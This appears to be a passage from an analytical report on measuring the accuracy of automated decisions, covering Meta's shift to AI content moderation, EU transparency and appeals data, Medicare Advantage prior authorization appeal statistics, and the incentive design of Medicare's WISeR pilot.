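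The reports describe prevalence as steady in most areas "with two exceptions" or "a few exceptions", and graphic content was an exception every time. Its measured prevalence roughly tripled over a year and a half, but each change was small, so a reader who saw only one report at a time would have missed the trend. It is unclear how much of the increase was real. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes one of the largest jumps mostly to new labelling practices, and the rise in 2026 may reflect wars or attacks that people filmed.

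The fall in mistakes is hard to interpret too. A platform that removes half as many posts will make about half as many wrongful removals without becoming more accurate. Social Media Today made this objection, citing a drop in action against bullying. Meta's later precision figures partly address it, because removing fewer posts doesn't raise precision by itself. But the December 2024 estimate excluded large spam attacks and the newer reports mention no such exclusion, so comparing them could overstate the progress.

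Spam can dominate an overall precision figure and hide errors in smaller categories. Meta acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook each quarter, and on fewer than ten million posts for violence and incitement. Suppose it removes 300 million pieces of spam with 94% precision, meaning that 94% of those removals are correct, and 10 million alleged threats with 60% precision. Overall precision is 92.9%. If precision on threats falls to 40%, Meta removes another two million harmless posts, but overall precision falls only to 92.3%.

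Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how the company estimates the share of removed posts that broke its rules. Reviewers label a sample of removed posts, sometimes with two reviewers per post and a third to break ties. This is better than counting successful appeals, because the sample includes removals that nobody contested. But the published figure combines removals by software with removals by people, and reviewers' mistakes can affect it.

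When Meta scaled back its moderation in 2025, it made its software more cautious and searched for fewer kinds of violation, but it didn't replace the software with people. The results are therefore better evidence about how strict an automated system should be than about whether people or software should make the decision, though they are sometimes taken as proof that people moderate better than AI.

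The newest figures are fairly encouraging for AI. Meta credits language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% by mid-2026. Overall precision held steady on Facebook and rose on Instagram from just over 87% in the third quarter of 2025 to about 92%, so the share of Instagram removals that were wrong fell by more than a third. A general collapse in accuracy caused by the move to AI should have been visible in these figures.

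Meta announced in March 2026 that it would use AI to help measure prevalence, starting with its next reports. If similar models remove posts and label the sample, they may miss the same violations. A coded insult that both miss would stay up and be left out of the count of rule-breaking views. Meta could guard against this by having people label part of the sample without seeing the AI's answer.

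### What European records add

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report more detail than Meta's global reports contain. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers the first half of 2025 and counts removals by policy and by whether they were automated. The table shows some of the results for ordinary posts, excluding advertisements and items for sale.

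| Policy | Removals in the EU | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% |
| All policies | 23.8 million | 81% |

Software made four fifths of the removals, but nearly half of all removals were spam. People still decided most cases of bullying and incitement, where a joke between friends can look like a threat. Software could therefore have a lower overall error rate than people simply because it handles the spam, so comparing the two rates is risky.

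TikTok relies on automation even more. In the second half of 2025 it removed 112 million items in the EU, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Automated systems handled 93.8% of the violating content without prior human review, and TikTok later confirmed that 97.6% of those decisions were accurate. If both percentages apply to the 112 million, about 2.5 million automated removals were wrong.

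TikTok's error rate of 2.4% looks far better than Meta's 9%, but the comparison may be unfair to Meta. Meta's rate comes from a sample of removals, whether or not users contested them. If TikTok counts a removal as accurate unless an appeal succeeds, then mistaken removals that users don't appeal count as accurate. A platform that looks harder for its own mistakes will tend to report more of them. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) found that comparable figures for prevalence were also scarce. As far as its authors knew, only Facebook, YouTube and Snap published prevalence figures.

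Appeals show that platforms make many mistakes. In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions about users' content or accounts, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that about 30% of 165 million contested decisions were overturned. Independent bodies that hear disputes outside the platforms overturned decisions in 52% of more than 1,800 cases, some involving Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

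These rates can't be applied to uncontested decisions because of selective feedback. People are more likely to appeal when they think they were right, and those who go on to an independent body are even more determined. In addition, the totals include mistakes by both human moderators and software.

Platforms also make the mistake of leaving harmful posts up. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body, hears complaints about these posts as well as about wrongful removals, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It received over 24,000 complaints in the year to March 2026, and Courthouse News reports that it found platforms repeatedly leaving up hateful content while deleting legitimate posts. A platform could reduce either kind of mistake by making more of the other.

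### Why removal counts and the proactive rate can't settle the dispute

After Meta cut back automation in early 2025, it removed fewer posts in several policy areas. Its proactive rate, the share of content it acted on that it had found before users reported it, also fell. Meta attributed both changes partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes. Such declines are usually read as a sign of worse moderation, which was only partly true here, since slightly more bullying and graphic content got through but fewer people lost posts that broke no rule.

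An invented example shows why the figures are so uninformative. A platform has 1,000 rule-breaking posts. Its old system removes 600 of them, along with 60 harmless posts. Users had reported 200 of those 660 posts before they were removed. Its new system removes the same 600 rule-breaking posts and 400 harmless ones that nobody reported. Removals rise from 660 to 1,000, and the proactive rate, the share of removed posts that no user had reported first, rises from 70% to 80%. Readers are no safer, because the same rule-breaking posts are removed, and users lose 340 more harmless posts.

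Meta still promotes such figures in areas where it wants to show progress. It removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. These figures don't measure how many scams people saw, how many they fell for, or how many honest advertisers lost business.

### The dispute over Meta's move to AI

In March 2026 Meta announced that over the next few years it would rely less on outside contractors for enforcement and more on advanced AI. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) lists Accenture among those contractors. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) cites Financial Times figures showing that by June language models had replaced people for about half of review requests, and that Meta was aiming for at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year. It also reports that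 some employees warned the change was too fast and had too little oversight.

The share of reviews that AI handles is moderation's equivalent of the containment rate and is no better as a guide to quality. The Financial Times also reported expected savings of billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that cost is the motive and cites its accuracy tests.

Account bans are a particular worry because a user can lose their contacts, photographs and business page all at once. Meta promised in March that people would still play a key role in appeals against disabled accounts. Yet in July, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that users who lost an account by mistake could often appeal only through more AI. Both could be true if a person makes the final decision but many users never reach that person. The Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews Meta's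 decisions, has also taken up the subject in its first review of how the company disables accounts.

The most public mistakes came during the autumn elections. On 17 October Instagram suspended the account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. Meta first blamed an unusually high rate of activity. The next day it said its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in rapid bursts and had wrongly taken the account down. It also blamed system errors for restrictions on a Senate candidate in Florida.

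In Brazil, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign accused Meta of restricting its posts and favouring Lula's opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. The campaign also complained that automatic translation had turned "Flávio, future prisoner" into "Flávio future president". Meta denied treating the candidates unequally and blamed technical errors. Prosecutors replied that the errors differed between candidates, which they thought undermined that explanation. Bolsonaro's campaign later claimed unfair treatment too. Meta described 17 measures to the electoral court, including a human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on a presidential campaign's advertising account.

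These cases are serious, but they provide little evidence about the language models that replaced reviewers, because a security system suspended the No Kings account and a translation tool garbled the comments about Bolsonaro. The cases are better evidence that a platform needs people who can quickly find and reverse automated mistakes. No Kings got its account back within hours, after a public outcry that an ordinary user could not have raised.

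Staff say this capacity is shrinking. Meta employees told the Guardian that AI systems miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and take down posts they shouldn't. They also said some teams have only half or two thirds of their former staff. One described trying to contact certain teams and finding that they no longer existed. Another said even users who know someone at Meta struggle to reach anyone who can help.

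Those employees have inside knowledge, but they mostly see the cases that go wrong, and some may fear for their jobs. In its reply, Meta denied any political bias, repeated the 13% and 10% figures, and pointed out that users can appeal. It didn't give results for other languages or address the difficulty of getting mistakes fixed. Both accounts could be true, since AI could make fewer mistakes than people overall but more in Arabic or in political satire, while the remaining mistakes become harder to correct.

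### The case for automation

Platforms would need automation even if people made better decisions, because there are far too few moderators. The hate speech study simulated review by the number of moderators that platforms reported employing. Even with software ranking the posts for them, these moderators prevented only 24.5% of the exposure to hate speech on average across six languages. Without automated decisions, most posts would not be reviewed at all.

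Speed also matters because, as Facebook (2019) explained, people see some harmful content before the platform detects it or while it is waiting for review. Facebook's EU report gives a median of 9.2 hours to act on users' notices of illegal content, all of which people review. Many of those cases need legal judgement, but a scam or a livestreamed attack can do most of its harm in that time. Software can respond almost immediately, which reduces harm even if it removes the same posts that human reviewers would.

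Software can also detect patterns that a single reviewer would miss. Meta gives the example of a login from a new location, a changed password and an edited profile, which look innocent separately but together can indicate a stolen account. In Meta's tests, the software also found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. The figure is Meta's own, but the explanation is plausible. Scams are also better suited to full automation than satire, because detecting them depends less on understanding humor.

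In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, four co-chairs of the Oversight Board, list sparing people from reviewing "the most odious and harmful content" among the potential benefits of Meta's plan. They also hope for fewer wrongful removals and better explanations to users, though in the title they call the approach "not without risk". Meta has long outsourced content review, including to poorly paid staff in Kenya. Having fewer people watch videos of abuse all day is a real gain, but none of the figures for accuracy, removals or prevalence measure it.

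That benefit doesn't require automating everything. Copies of a known abuse video need no new human judgement, so software can remove them before a reviewer has to watch. Deciding whether a slur is hostile rarely traumatises a reviewer, and software in the outside tests got this kind of decision wrong. A platform could automate the first task, leave the second to people, and publish separate error rates for each language and policy, ideally from random audits. Meta's plan partly follows this division by assigning repetitive reviews of graphic content to AI and the most complex decisions to people. Its target of 90% automation in some categories will be easier to judge once Meta names them.

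## Appeals data on insurance denials

Meta checks a sample of the posts it removes, whether or not anyone contested them. American health insurers publish no such check on the care they refuse to cover, so outsiders judge the refusals mainly by what happens on appeal. In Medicare Advantage, most people who appeal win. According to AcademyHealth's evidence guide *Prior Authorization Reform* (2026), the American Hospital Association takes this as a sign that insurers refuse large amounts of appropriate care. But patients and doctors appeal only about one refusal in nine, and their success doesn't show how many of the other refusals were wrong.

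### Where the figures come from

For several years, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to send CMS annual counts of prior authorization requests, refusals and appeals. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) uses these counts. In 2024, insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests, 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed.

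A newer rule extends public reporting to Medicaid managed care and to the Affordable Care Act (ACA) plans sold on the federal marketplace. Insurers had to post their 2025 figures on their websites by the end of March 2026. The figures exclude prescription drugs. In August, KFF published an analysis of the figures from 14 large insurers, which cover about 71 million people in the three programmes.

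| 2025 | Medicare Advantage | Medicaid managed care | ACA marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard requests denied | 12% | 14% | 18% |
| Urgent requests denied | 10% | 12% | 16% |
| Appealed standard denials overturned | 67% | 47% | 43% |
| Median time to decide a standard request | 1 day | 1 day | 0.9 days |
| Median time to decide an urgent request | 0.4 days | 0.8 days | 1 day |

Insurers decide quickly compared with the roughly two weeks that the 2025 rules allowed for a standard request. KFF thinks AI and electronic requests probably explain part of the speed. However, the measured time ends at the first decision and leaves out appeals. Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care* reports that people who appealed a denial of nursing care waited about six days for the result, and 17% of them waited ten days or more. Many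 spend that time in a hospital bed. An insurer that denies such a patient's request within hours and reverses the denial a week later still records a fast decision.

The Medicare Advantage denial rates of 7.7% for 2024 and 12% for 2025 are not directly comparable. The 2024 rate is a share of all requests, but for 2025 KFF had only each insurer's percentage, which it weighted by membership. This gives more weight to insurers that receive few requests per member and deny a large share of them. In 2024, UnitedHealth received 1.0 request per member and denied 12.8%, while Elevance received 3.0 and denied 4.2%. If the two had equal membership, their average denial rate would be 8.5% when weighted by members but 6.4% when weighted by requests. They denied almost the same number of requests per member (0.128 and 0.126), although UnitedHealth's denial rate was about three times Elevance's.

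### Care after a hospital stay

Neither set of figures is broken down by type of care. The inspector general's office at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) obtained more detail from 19 insurers for one month, June 2024. According to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, those insurers cover 86% of Medicare Advantage members.

HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy after an illness, injury or operation. The insurers denied 12% of the requests. Patients and doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of the denials that were appealed.

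A companion report, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers rehabilitation hospitals and long-term care hospitals, where overturn rates were much lower. The table combines the two reports with denial and appeal rates from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). The last row is the product of the three rates above it.

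| June 2024 | Skilled nursing facility | Rehabilitation hospital | Long-term care hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests denied | 12% | 54% | 65% |
| Denials appealed | 18% | 31% | 36% |
| Appealed denials overturned | 95% | 43% | 36% |
| Denials overturned per 100 requests | 2.1 | 7.2 | 8.4 |

Nursing admissions have by far the highest overturn rate of the three services. Yet insurers refused and then had to approve about two of every 100 requests for nursing admission, compared with seven or eight of every 100 for the other facilities. A regulator that ranked services by overturn rate would look first at the one where the smallest share of requests went through a needless refusal and appeal.

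The contractor naviHealth, whose nH Predict tool is the subject of lawsuits, processed half of the nursing requests. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers did the work themselves and 9% for other contractors. On appeal, insurers overturned 97% of naviHealth's denials. That sounds damning, but the other reviewers' denials fared almost as badly. With half the requests and a 14% denial rate, naviHealth accounts for about 58% of all the denials. If people appealed its decisions as often as anyone else's, the overturn rate for the rest must have been about 92%:

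(95 − 0.58 × 97) / 0.42 = 92

Case mix does not seem to fully explain naviHealth's higher denial rate. Even among people who already lived in nursing homes, its rate was nearly 50% higher than that of other Medicare Advantage insurers, according to a letter to UnitedHealthcare from two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026). Case mix could still explain part of the difference, since insurers and contractors refused 40% of requests from nursing home residents and only 11% of the others. Ownership may matter as well as software. NaviHealth belongs to UnitedHealth Group, a for-profit company, and LeadingAge reports that for-profit insurers denied 13% of nursing requests and non-profit insurers 8%.

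### How many denials would fail if everyone appealed

Suppose that people appeal a share *a* of all denials and that insurers overturn a share *r* of those. At one extreme, every denial that nobody appealed would have survived an appeal. At the other, every one of them would have been overturned. The share of all denials that would be overturned if everyone appealed therefore lies between these bounds:

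Lower bound = a × r

Upper bound = a × r + (1 − a)

For Medicare Advantage in 2024, this gives:

0.115 × 0.807 = 0.093, or 9.3%

0.093 + 0.885 = 0.978, or 97.8%

Between about 380,000 and 4 million of the 4.1 million denials, then, would have been overturned on appeal. The distance between the bounds is always 1 − a, the share of denials that nobody appealed, so a higher overturn rate moves the range, but only more appeals can narrow it.

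| | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| All Medicare Advantage denials, 2024 | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 17.1% | 99.1% |
| Rehabilitation hospitals, June 2024 | 13.3% | 82.3% |
| Long-term care hospitals, June 2024 | 13.0% | 77.0% |

The range can be even wider for a single company. Kaiser plan members appealed 1.6% of denials in 2024 and won 51% of those appeals, so the bounds are 0.8% and 99.2%. Nobody can calculate bounds from the 2025 figures, because insurers had to publish the overturn rate but not the share of denials appealed.

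The bounds also depend on the assumption that insurers would handle appeals the same way if there were many more of them. An insurer that now gives in because appeals are rare might fight harder if everyone appealed, which would put the true figure below the calculated range.

### Why appeals are not a random sample

AcademyHealth points out that people who appeal tend to have stronger cases, so the rate among those who didn't appeal is probably lower than 80.7%. Appeals against platforms are affected by the same selective feedback. Applying the 80.7% to all denials would therefore probably overstate the number that were wrong, at about 3.3 million.

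An insurer could publish the same appeal and overturn rates whether 130 or 600 of its 1,000 denials were wrong. Suppose people appeal 115 of the denials and win 93, and that appeals always reach the right answer. Perhaps 130 denials were wrong, and patients or doctors recognised and appealed most of those (93), along with 22 of the 870 correct ones. Or perhaps 600 were wrong, and people appealed 22 of the 400 correct ones but only 93 of the wrong ones, because the process was too difficult for the other people wrongly denied.

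Some people with strong cases do give up. The Medicare Rights Center often hears from helpline callers who don't know how to begin an appeal or can't wait for the result. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance* attributes the small number of appeals partly to how hard insurers' letters are to understand. Even with an excellent case, a stroke patient with no family nearby may have no realistic way to appeal.

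Checking a random sample of all denials, appealed or not, avoids this problem. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) took this approach with 250 prior authorization denials that 15 large insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts compared each case with the rule the insurer had cited, and doctors read the medical records when the answer depended on clinical need. If a doctor thought the care was necessary, a panel of three had to agree.

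The audit estimated that 13% of the denials were for care that met Medicare's coverage rules. In 2018, insurers reversed about 86,000 of 1.5 million denials on appeal, which gives a lower bound of 5.7% for the share that were wrong. The audit's estimate is more than twice that lower bound but far below 80%. It is the best available estimate of how often denials are wrong, although a simple random sample of 250 would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, and the audit excluded some of its cases as ineligible.

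The 13% is also an average across all types of care in 2019. For nursing admissions in June 2024, successful appeals alone amounted to 17.1% of denials. Either these denials were wrong more often than the average denial in 2019, or insurers reversed many correct denials.

### Why insurers reverse so many denials

Insurers say that missing paperwork accounts for many reversals. *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings*, published by Becker's, quotes the industry association AHIP objecting that the 2026 reports left out this common reason. In these cases, a doctor's office sends an incomplete request, the insurer refuses it, the office adds the missing record, and the insurer approves it. By this account, the first decision was correct given the information the insurer had.

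The explanation is plausible, and where it holds, software that points out a missing document before submission could prevent the denial. But the 2022 audit found that the insurers sometimes caused the paperwork problem. One refused a medication for incontinence because it lacked records of the patient's earlier use, although the doctor had already sent them. In other cases, the insurer applied stricter criteria than Medicare's. One denied a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years, although Medicare's rule contained no such limit. AcademyHealth notes that patients who needed the care waited for it whether the review or the paperwork was at fault.

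Insurers may also reverse a denial to keep it from reaching outside reviewers. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a denial and the independent reviewer overturns it, the reversal counts against the plan's star rating, a public quality score. KFF suggests that insurers might prefer to reverse the denial themselves, especially if they expect few appeals. HHS OIG offers a more charitable explanation, that the prospect of outside review makes insurers consider the appeal more carefully. Both explanations are consistent with the lower overturn rates in Medicaid managed care and the ACA marketplaces, which don't automatically refer upheld denials to outside review.

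UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of its appealed nursing denials, according to the senators' letter. A rate so close to 100% gives almost no information about which denials were wrong. The appeals may all have been strong, or the company may have approved nearly every appeal as a matter of routine.

The companion report shows that insurers did uphold most of the appealed denials for rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals, in the same month and under the same rules on outside review. This may be because more of those denials were right, or because those stays are expensive and an insurer saves more by refusing them. Traditional Medicare, the government-run programme, paid an average of $16,000 for a nursing facility stay in 2023, $24,000 for a rehabilitation hospital stay and $43,000 for a long-term care hospital stay. The overturn rate for rehabilitation hospitals ranged from 14% at one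 insurer to 86% at another, which suggests that company policy strongly affects the outcome.

Outside reviewers have no star rating to protect, so their decisions are better evidence of error in the cases that reach them. Joseph Dov Bruch and colleagues studied such reviews in New York, where reviewers overturned 46.7% of 51,394 denials between 2019 and 2025, according to MHANYS's *Huge Rates of Insurance Denials Get Overturned by Independent Review Experts*. A separate study of four states, with most cases also from New York, found that reviewers overturned 46% of denials from 2019 to 2023, according to Becker's *Health plans losing nearly half of cases that reach independent medical review*. These patients kept going after losing at least one appeal, so they are even less typical than patients who appeal once.

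In the New York study, the share of appealed denials that reviewers overturned rose from 38% in 2019 to almost 53% in 2025. Healthcare Dive reports this alongside providers' complaints that denials have increased as insurers adopt AI. The timing is consistent with AI contributing to the rise, but the researchers didn't investigate the causes, and the number of appeals also grew. More appeals for home health care, where reviewers overturned 78% of denials, could have raised the average even if insurers' decisions had not changed.

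### Care that should be refused

Some denials rightly stop care of little value, and AcademyHealth finds strong evidence that prior authorization reduces spending on the services it targets. A study of 1.7 million people found that when Medicare began requiring it for repeated non-emergency ambulance rides, spending on those rides fell by 77%. The study detected no worsening in the measures of access and health it tracked. Without such review, traditional Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, a kind of wound dressing, rose from about $250 million in 2019 to over $10 billion five years later. Medicare Advantage plans, which restricted skin substitutes, spent about 93% less on them for similar patients.

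AHIP also cites HHS OIG's own earlier estimate that Medicare had paid rehabilitation hospitals, which treat patients after a hospital stay, $5.7 billion for unnecessary or unreasonable care. A 54% denial rate for those hospitals therefore doesn't prove that the decisions were bad. Appeals data can't settle the question, because nobody appeals an approval. An insurer that approved every request, including useless scans, would have a perfect appeals record because it would have no denials to overturn.

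Appeals data also leave out patients whose doctors never request treatment. According to AcademyHealth, prior authorization reduces care mostly by discouraging requests, so there is no denial to appeal. In the strongest study it cites, Medicare randomly assigned low-income people to drug plans. Those whose plan restricted a particular drug were 26.8% less likely to get it. The restrictions saved about $96 per person a year for about $10 in paperwork costs, not counting the cost to doctors' offices. About half of the patients steered away from a restricted drug took no drug at all, and nobody knows how many of them needed one. A stricter insurer could even report fewer denials if doctors stopped sending requests they expected to fail.

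Reform can distort the figures in the opposite direction. The Better Medicare Alliance (2026), an industry group, objected that the inspector general's data were two years old and that insurers had since dropped more than 15% of their Medicare Advantage prior authorizations. Suppose an insurer denies 12 of 100 requests, then stops requiring authorization for services that made up 15 of those requests and were always approved. It still denies 12 requests, but out of 85, so its denial rate rises to 14% although no patient is worse off.

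### Which denials involved AI

None of these figures separates denials involving AI from other denials. *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*, from Stanford Law School, cites a 2024 survey by insurance regulators which found that 84% of 93 large health insurers used AI for some operational purpose. That purpose could be anything from recommending denials to sorting mail. The overturn rates show a gap in measurement, but they don't show what effect AI had.

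Comparing naviHealth with the other reviewers doesn't isolate the effect of automated tools, because HHS OIG grouped requests by the company that processed them, not by the tools it used, and insurers' own staff may rely on software too. In their July letter, the senators had to ask UnitedHealthcare which AI tools it uses to evaluate care and whether it still bars AI from making final denials.

A comparison would also need an error rate for human reviewers, which is probably high. Stanford HAI notes that many denials appear to be wrong whether people or older software made them. The 2022 audit also sampled denied bills for care that patients had already received and estimated that 18% of those denials were wrong. Most of the errors came from staff who overlooked a document or misread a rule, or from badly programmed systems. One insurer's software had picked the wrong tax number for a physical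 therapist, and the insurer said the same fault might have affected 163 other bills. A careless reviewer also repeats mistakes, but a software fault can affect every similar bill until someone notices it.

Congress is considering a partial remedy, a bill that would make Medicare Advantage insurers report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI. A House committee approved it unanimously in July 2026. Its effect would depend heavily on how the use of technology is defined, because an insurer could plausibly call a denial human if software recommended it and a doctor signed it after a few seconds. HHS OIG has separately asked CMS to collect data on every request, including the type of service and the contractor, and CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation.

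Even with complete reporting, software and human reviewers would still be handling different cases. Insurers tend to automate the easy approvals first, which would give software a low denial rate even if it judged hard requests badly. AcademyHealth found no rigorous evaluation of electronic submission or the new deadlines, and the strong studies it cites compare prior authorization with no prior authorization rather than software with people. Medicare's WISeR pilot, which has comparison states and a planned six-year evaluation, should provide better evidence on AI-supported review, although it also compares against places that mostly had no review before.

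## Programme records from Medicare's WISeR pilot

Outsiders can learn more about Medicare's WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) pilot than they usually can about a private insurer's reviews, because CMS publishes the payment formula and a lawsuit has made many of the agency's working records public. The pilot began on 1 January 2026 and is due to run until the end of 2031. It covers traditional Medicare in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors there had rarely needed advance approval to treat patients under traditional Medicare. CMS assigned one technology firm to each state. The firms use AI and clinicians to review 13 kinds of treatment, including spinal injections for pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes.

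CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says the agency chose treatments with a history of fraud or overuse, some of which can injure patients who don't need them. About 207,500 people in the six states had at least one of the treatments in 2024, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026).

Doctors may treat the patient without first submitting a request. The firm then reviews the bill before Medicare pays it, so a hospital that implants a stimulator without asking may never be paid.

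### What a denial is worth

Medicare's regular regional contractors recover the cost of their reviews whatever they decide. A WISeR firm instead earns a share of the spending that its denials avert. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the payment for each denial that stands:

Payment = B × (1 − d) × r × q

- B is the regional benchmark, the average amount Medicare paid for visits that included the treatment, usually over the previous 12 months and without the patient's share.
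- d is the discount. It equals the share of claims for that treatment that contractors in the state already refused as medically unnecessary in 2025, so the firm earns nothing for savings that predate it.
- r is the payment rate, 25%.
- q is the quality adjustment. A firm that scores at least 85% on CMS's quality measures keeps its full payment, one that scores from 60% to 84% keeps 95%, and one below 60% keeps 90%.

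Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration* gives an earlier figure of up to 20% of savings, which it attributes to the group that sued. The guide gives 25%. CMS changed the payment method in December 2025, which may explain the difference.

A firm loses its payment if someone gets the denial reversed. If p is the chance of that, a wrongful denial has an expected value of:

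B × (1 − d) × r × q × (1 − p)

The firm must also pay for its reviews. Since approving a request also costs money, the relevant figure is the extra cost of denying it, such as a clinician's time, a second review and a call with the patient's doctor. The table compares a nerve stimulator, for which KFF gives an average price of $17,200 in 2024, with an injection at an invented price of $500. It assumes a discount of 5%, a 50% chance of reversal and $300 in extra costs.

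| | Nerve stimulator | Injection |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | $17,200 | $500 |
| Payment if the denial stands | $4,085 | $119 |
| Expected payment for a wrongful denial | $2,043 | $59 |
| Expected gain after extra costs | $1,743 | −$241 |
| The same gain with the lowest quality score | $1,538 | −$247 |

On these assumptions, wrongly denying a stimulator is profitable for the firm unless the chance of reversal exceeds about 93%, while wrongly denying an injection loses money. The usual criticism that WISeR pays firms to deny care is therefore much stronger for expensive treatments than for cheap ones, although many of the public complaints concern injections.

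The result for injections depends on a denial costing the firm an extra $300. If AI cut that to $30, the firm would gain $29 from wrongly denying the injection. Cheaper reviews are the intended benefit of automation, but here they would also remove a deterrent to careless denials.

The formula has no term for a correct approval, so the firm's only direct reward is for one part of its job, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model. The formula also doesn't subtract the cost of any care the patient receives instead. A patient who is refused an injection may end up having surgery, and Medicare would pay for the surgery while still crediting the firm with saving the price of the injection. According to the guide, nobody knows what a doctor would have billed without WISeR.

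### How well the safeguards work

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that several safeguards discourage wrongful denials. The most valuable is probably the rule against paying a firm for a denial that is later reversed, because the firm can lose the whole payment. How often the rule applies depends on how easily doctors can get denials reversed.

They can do so in two ways. A doctor can resubmit the request as many times as necessary and ask to discuss it with one of the firm's clinicians. Or the doctor can provide the treatment anyway, wait for Medicare to refuse the bill, and appeal. Few hospitals will want to implant a $17,200 device when they expect Medicare to refuse the bill. Appeals are already uncommon in Medicare Advantage, where patients can appeal before treatment, so most reversals in WISeR will probably come from resubmissions.

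Anything that makes resubmission harder therefore raises the firm's expected income. In the stimulator example, cutting the chance of reversal from 50% to 20% raises the expected payment for a wrongful denial by about $1,226. In a letter to CMS, thirty-one House Democrats wrote that doctors were waiting up to 90 minutes on the phone just to schedule a discussion, which then took place a week or more later (Office of Representative DelBene, 2026). The firm gets paid if doctors give up, though long waits don't show that it wanted them to.

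CMS also says that a firm can earn only one payment per patient for a given treatment, however many times the doctor resubmits, so repeated denials earn nothing extra. But under the guide, a request made more than 120 days after the first decision counts as new, so a second denial could apparently earn a second payment. An approval that late also doesn't cancel the payment for the original denial, unless an appeal succeeds.

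The quality adjustment is weak. Records released in the lawsuit show that poor scores cut payments by only 5% to 10%, as the guide also states. A firm that falls from the top band to the bottom one makes up the loss if extra denials raise its pre-adjustment payments by about 11% (1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11). Below a score of 60%, further mistakes don't increase the percentage cut. The score combines accuracy with timeliness, so it doesn't measure only whether denials were right.

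CMS can impose stronger penalties by withholding payment altogether or removing a firm from the pilot. It must find wrongful denials before it can penalise firms for them, so its audits matter. CMS says it will audit the firms regularly. In June the House Democrats asked when it would release the first audit and complained that it had published no comprehensive data on how the pilot was working.

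A clinician must review every denial. Virtix Health, the firm for Washington, states on its *WISeR Model* page that a board-certified physician reviews each one and that technology alone never declines a request. But *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) reports that Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old from Seattle with a painful spinal condition, had three requests for a steroid injection refused and said he learned after the third that AI had made the decision.

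Magnuson's account conflicts with the rule, but a physician may have confirmed the software's recommendation without the patient knowing. Data on how often a firm's clinicians overrule the AI could provide some evidence of how careful these reviews are, though a low rate might mean either good software or inattentive clinicians.

The pilot also exempts reliable doctors from review. Doctors qualify if they submit at least ten requests in an assessment period and have at least 90% of them approved, and the firms may lower that threshold but not raise it. This should reduce paperwork, but it also gives a firm a reason to keep a doctor who orders expensive treatments just below 90%, because it can't earn anything from an exempt doctor. A firm also has a reason to exempt doctors whose requests it would nearly always approve, since reviewing them costs money and brings in none.

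### What the released records show

Much of the evidence about WISeR's first months comes from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records in March 2026. EFF published about 1,000 pages in September, and Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced over 800 more in October in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*. EFF chooses which findings to highlight, and it campaigns against the way WISeR uses AI, but the documents come from CMS, its contractors and the firms. They include regular status reports that the regional contractors wrote for CMS.

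According to EFF, those reports show that the firms failed to answer a significant number of requests within the 72 hours CMS expects. One request had gone unanswered for 83 days. Two firms together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. CMS required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan.

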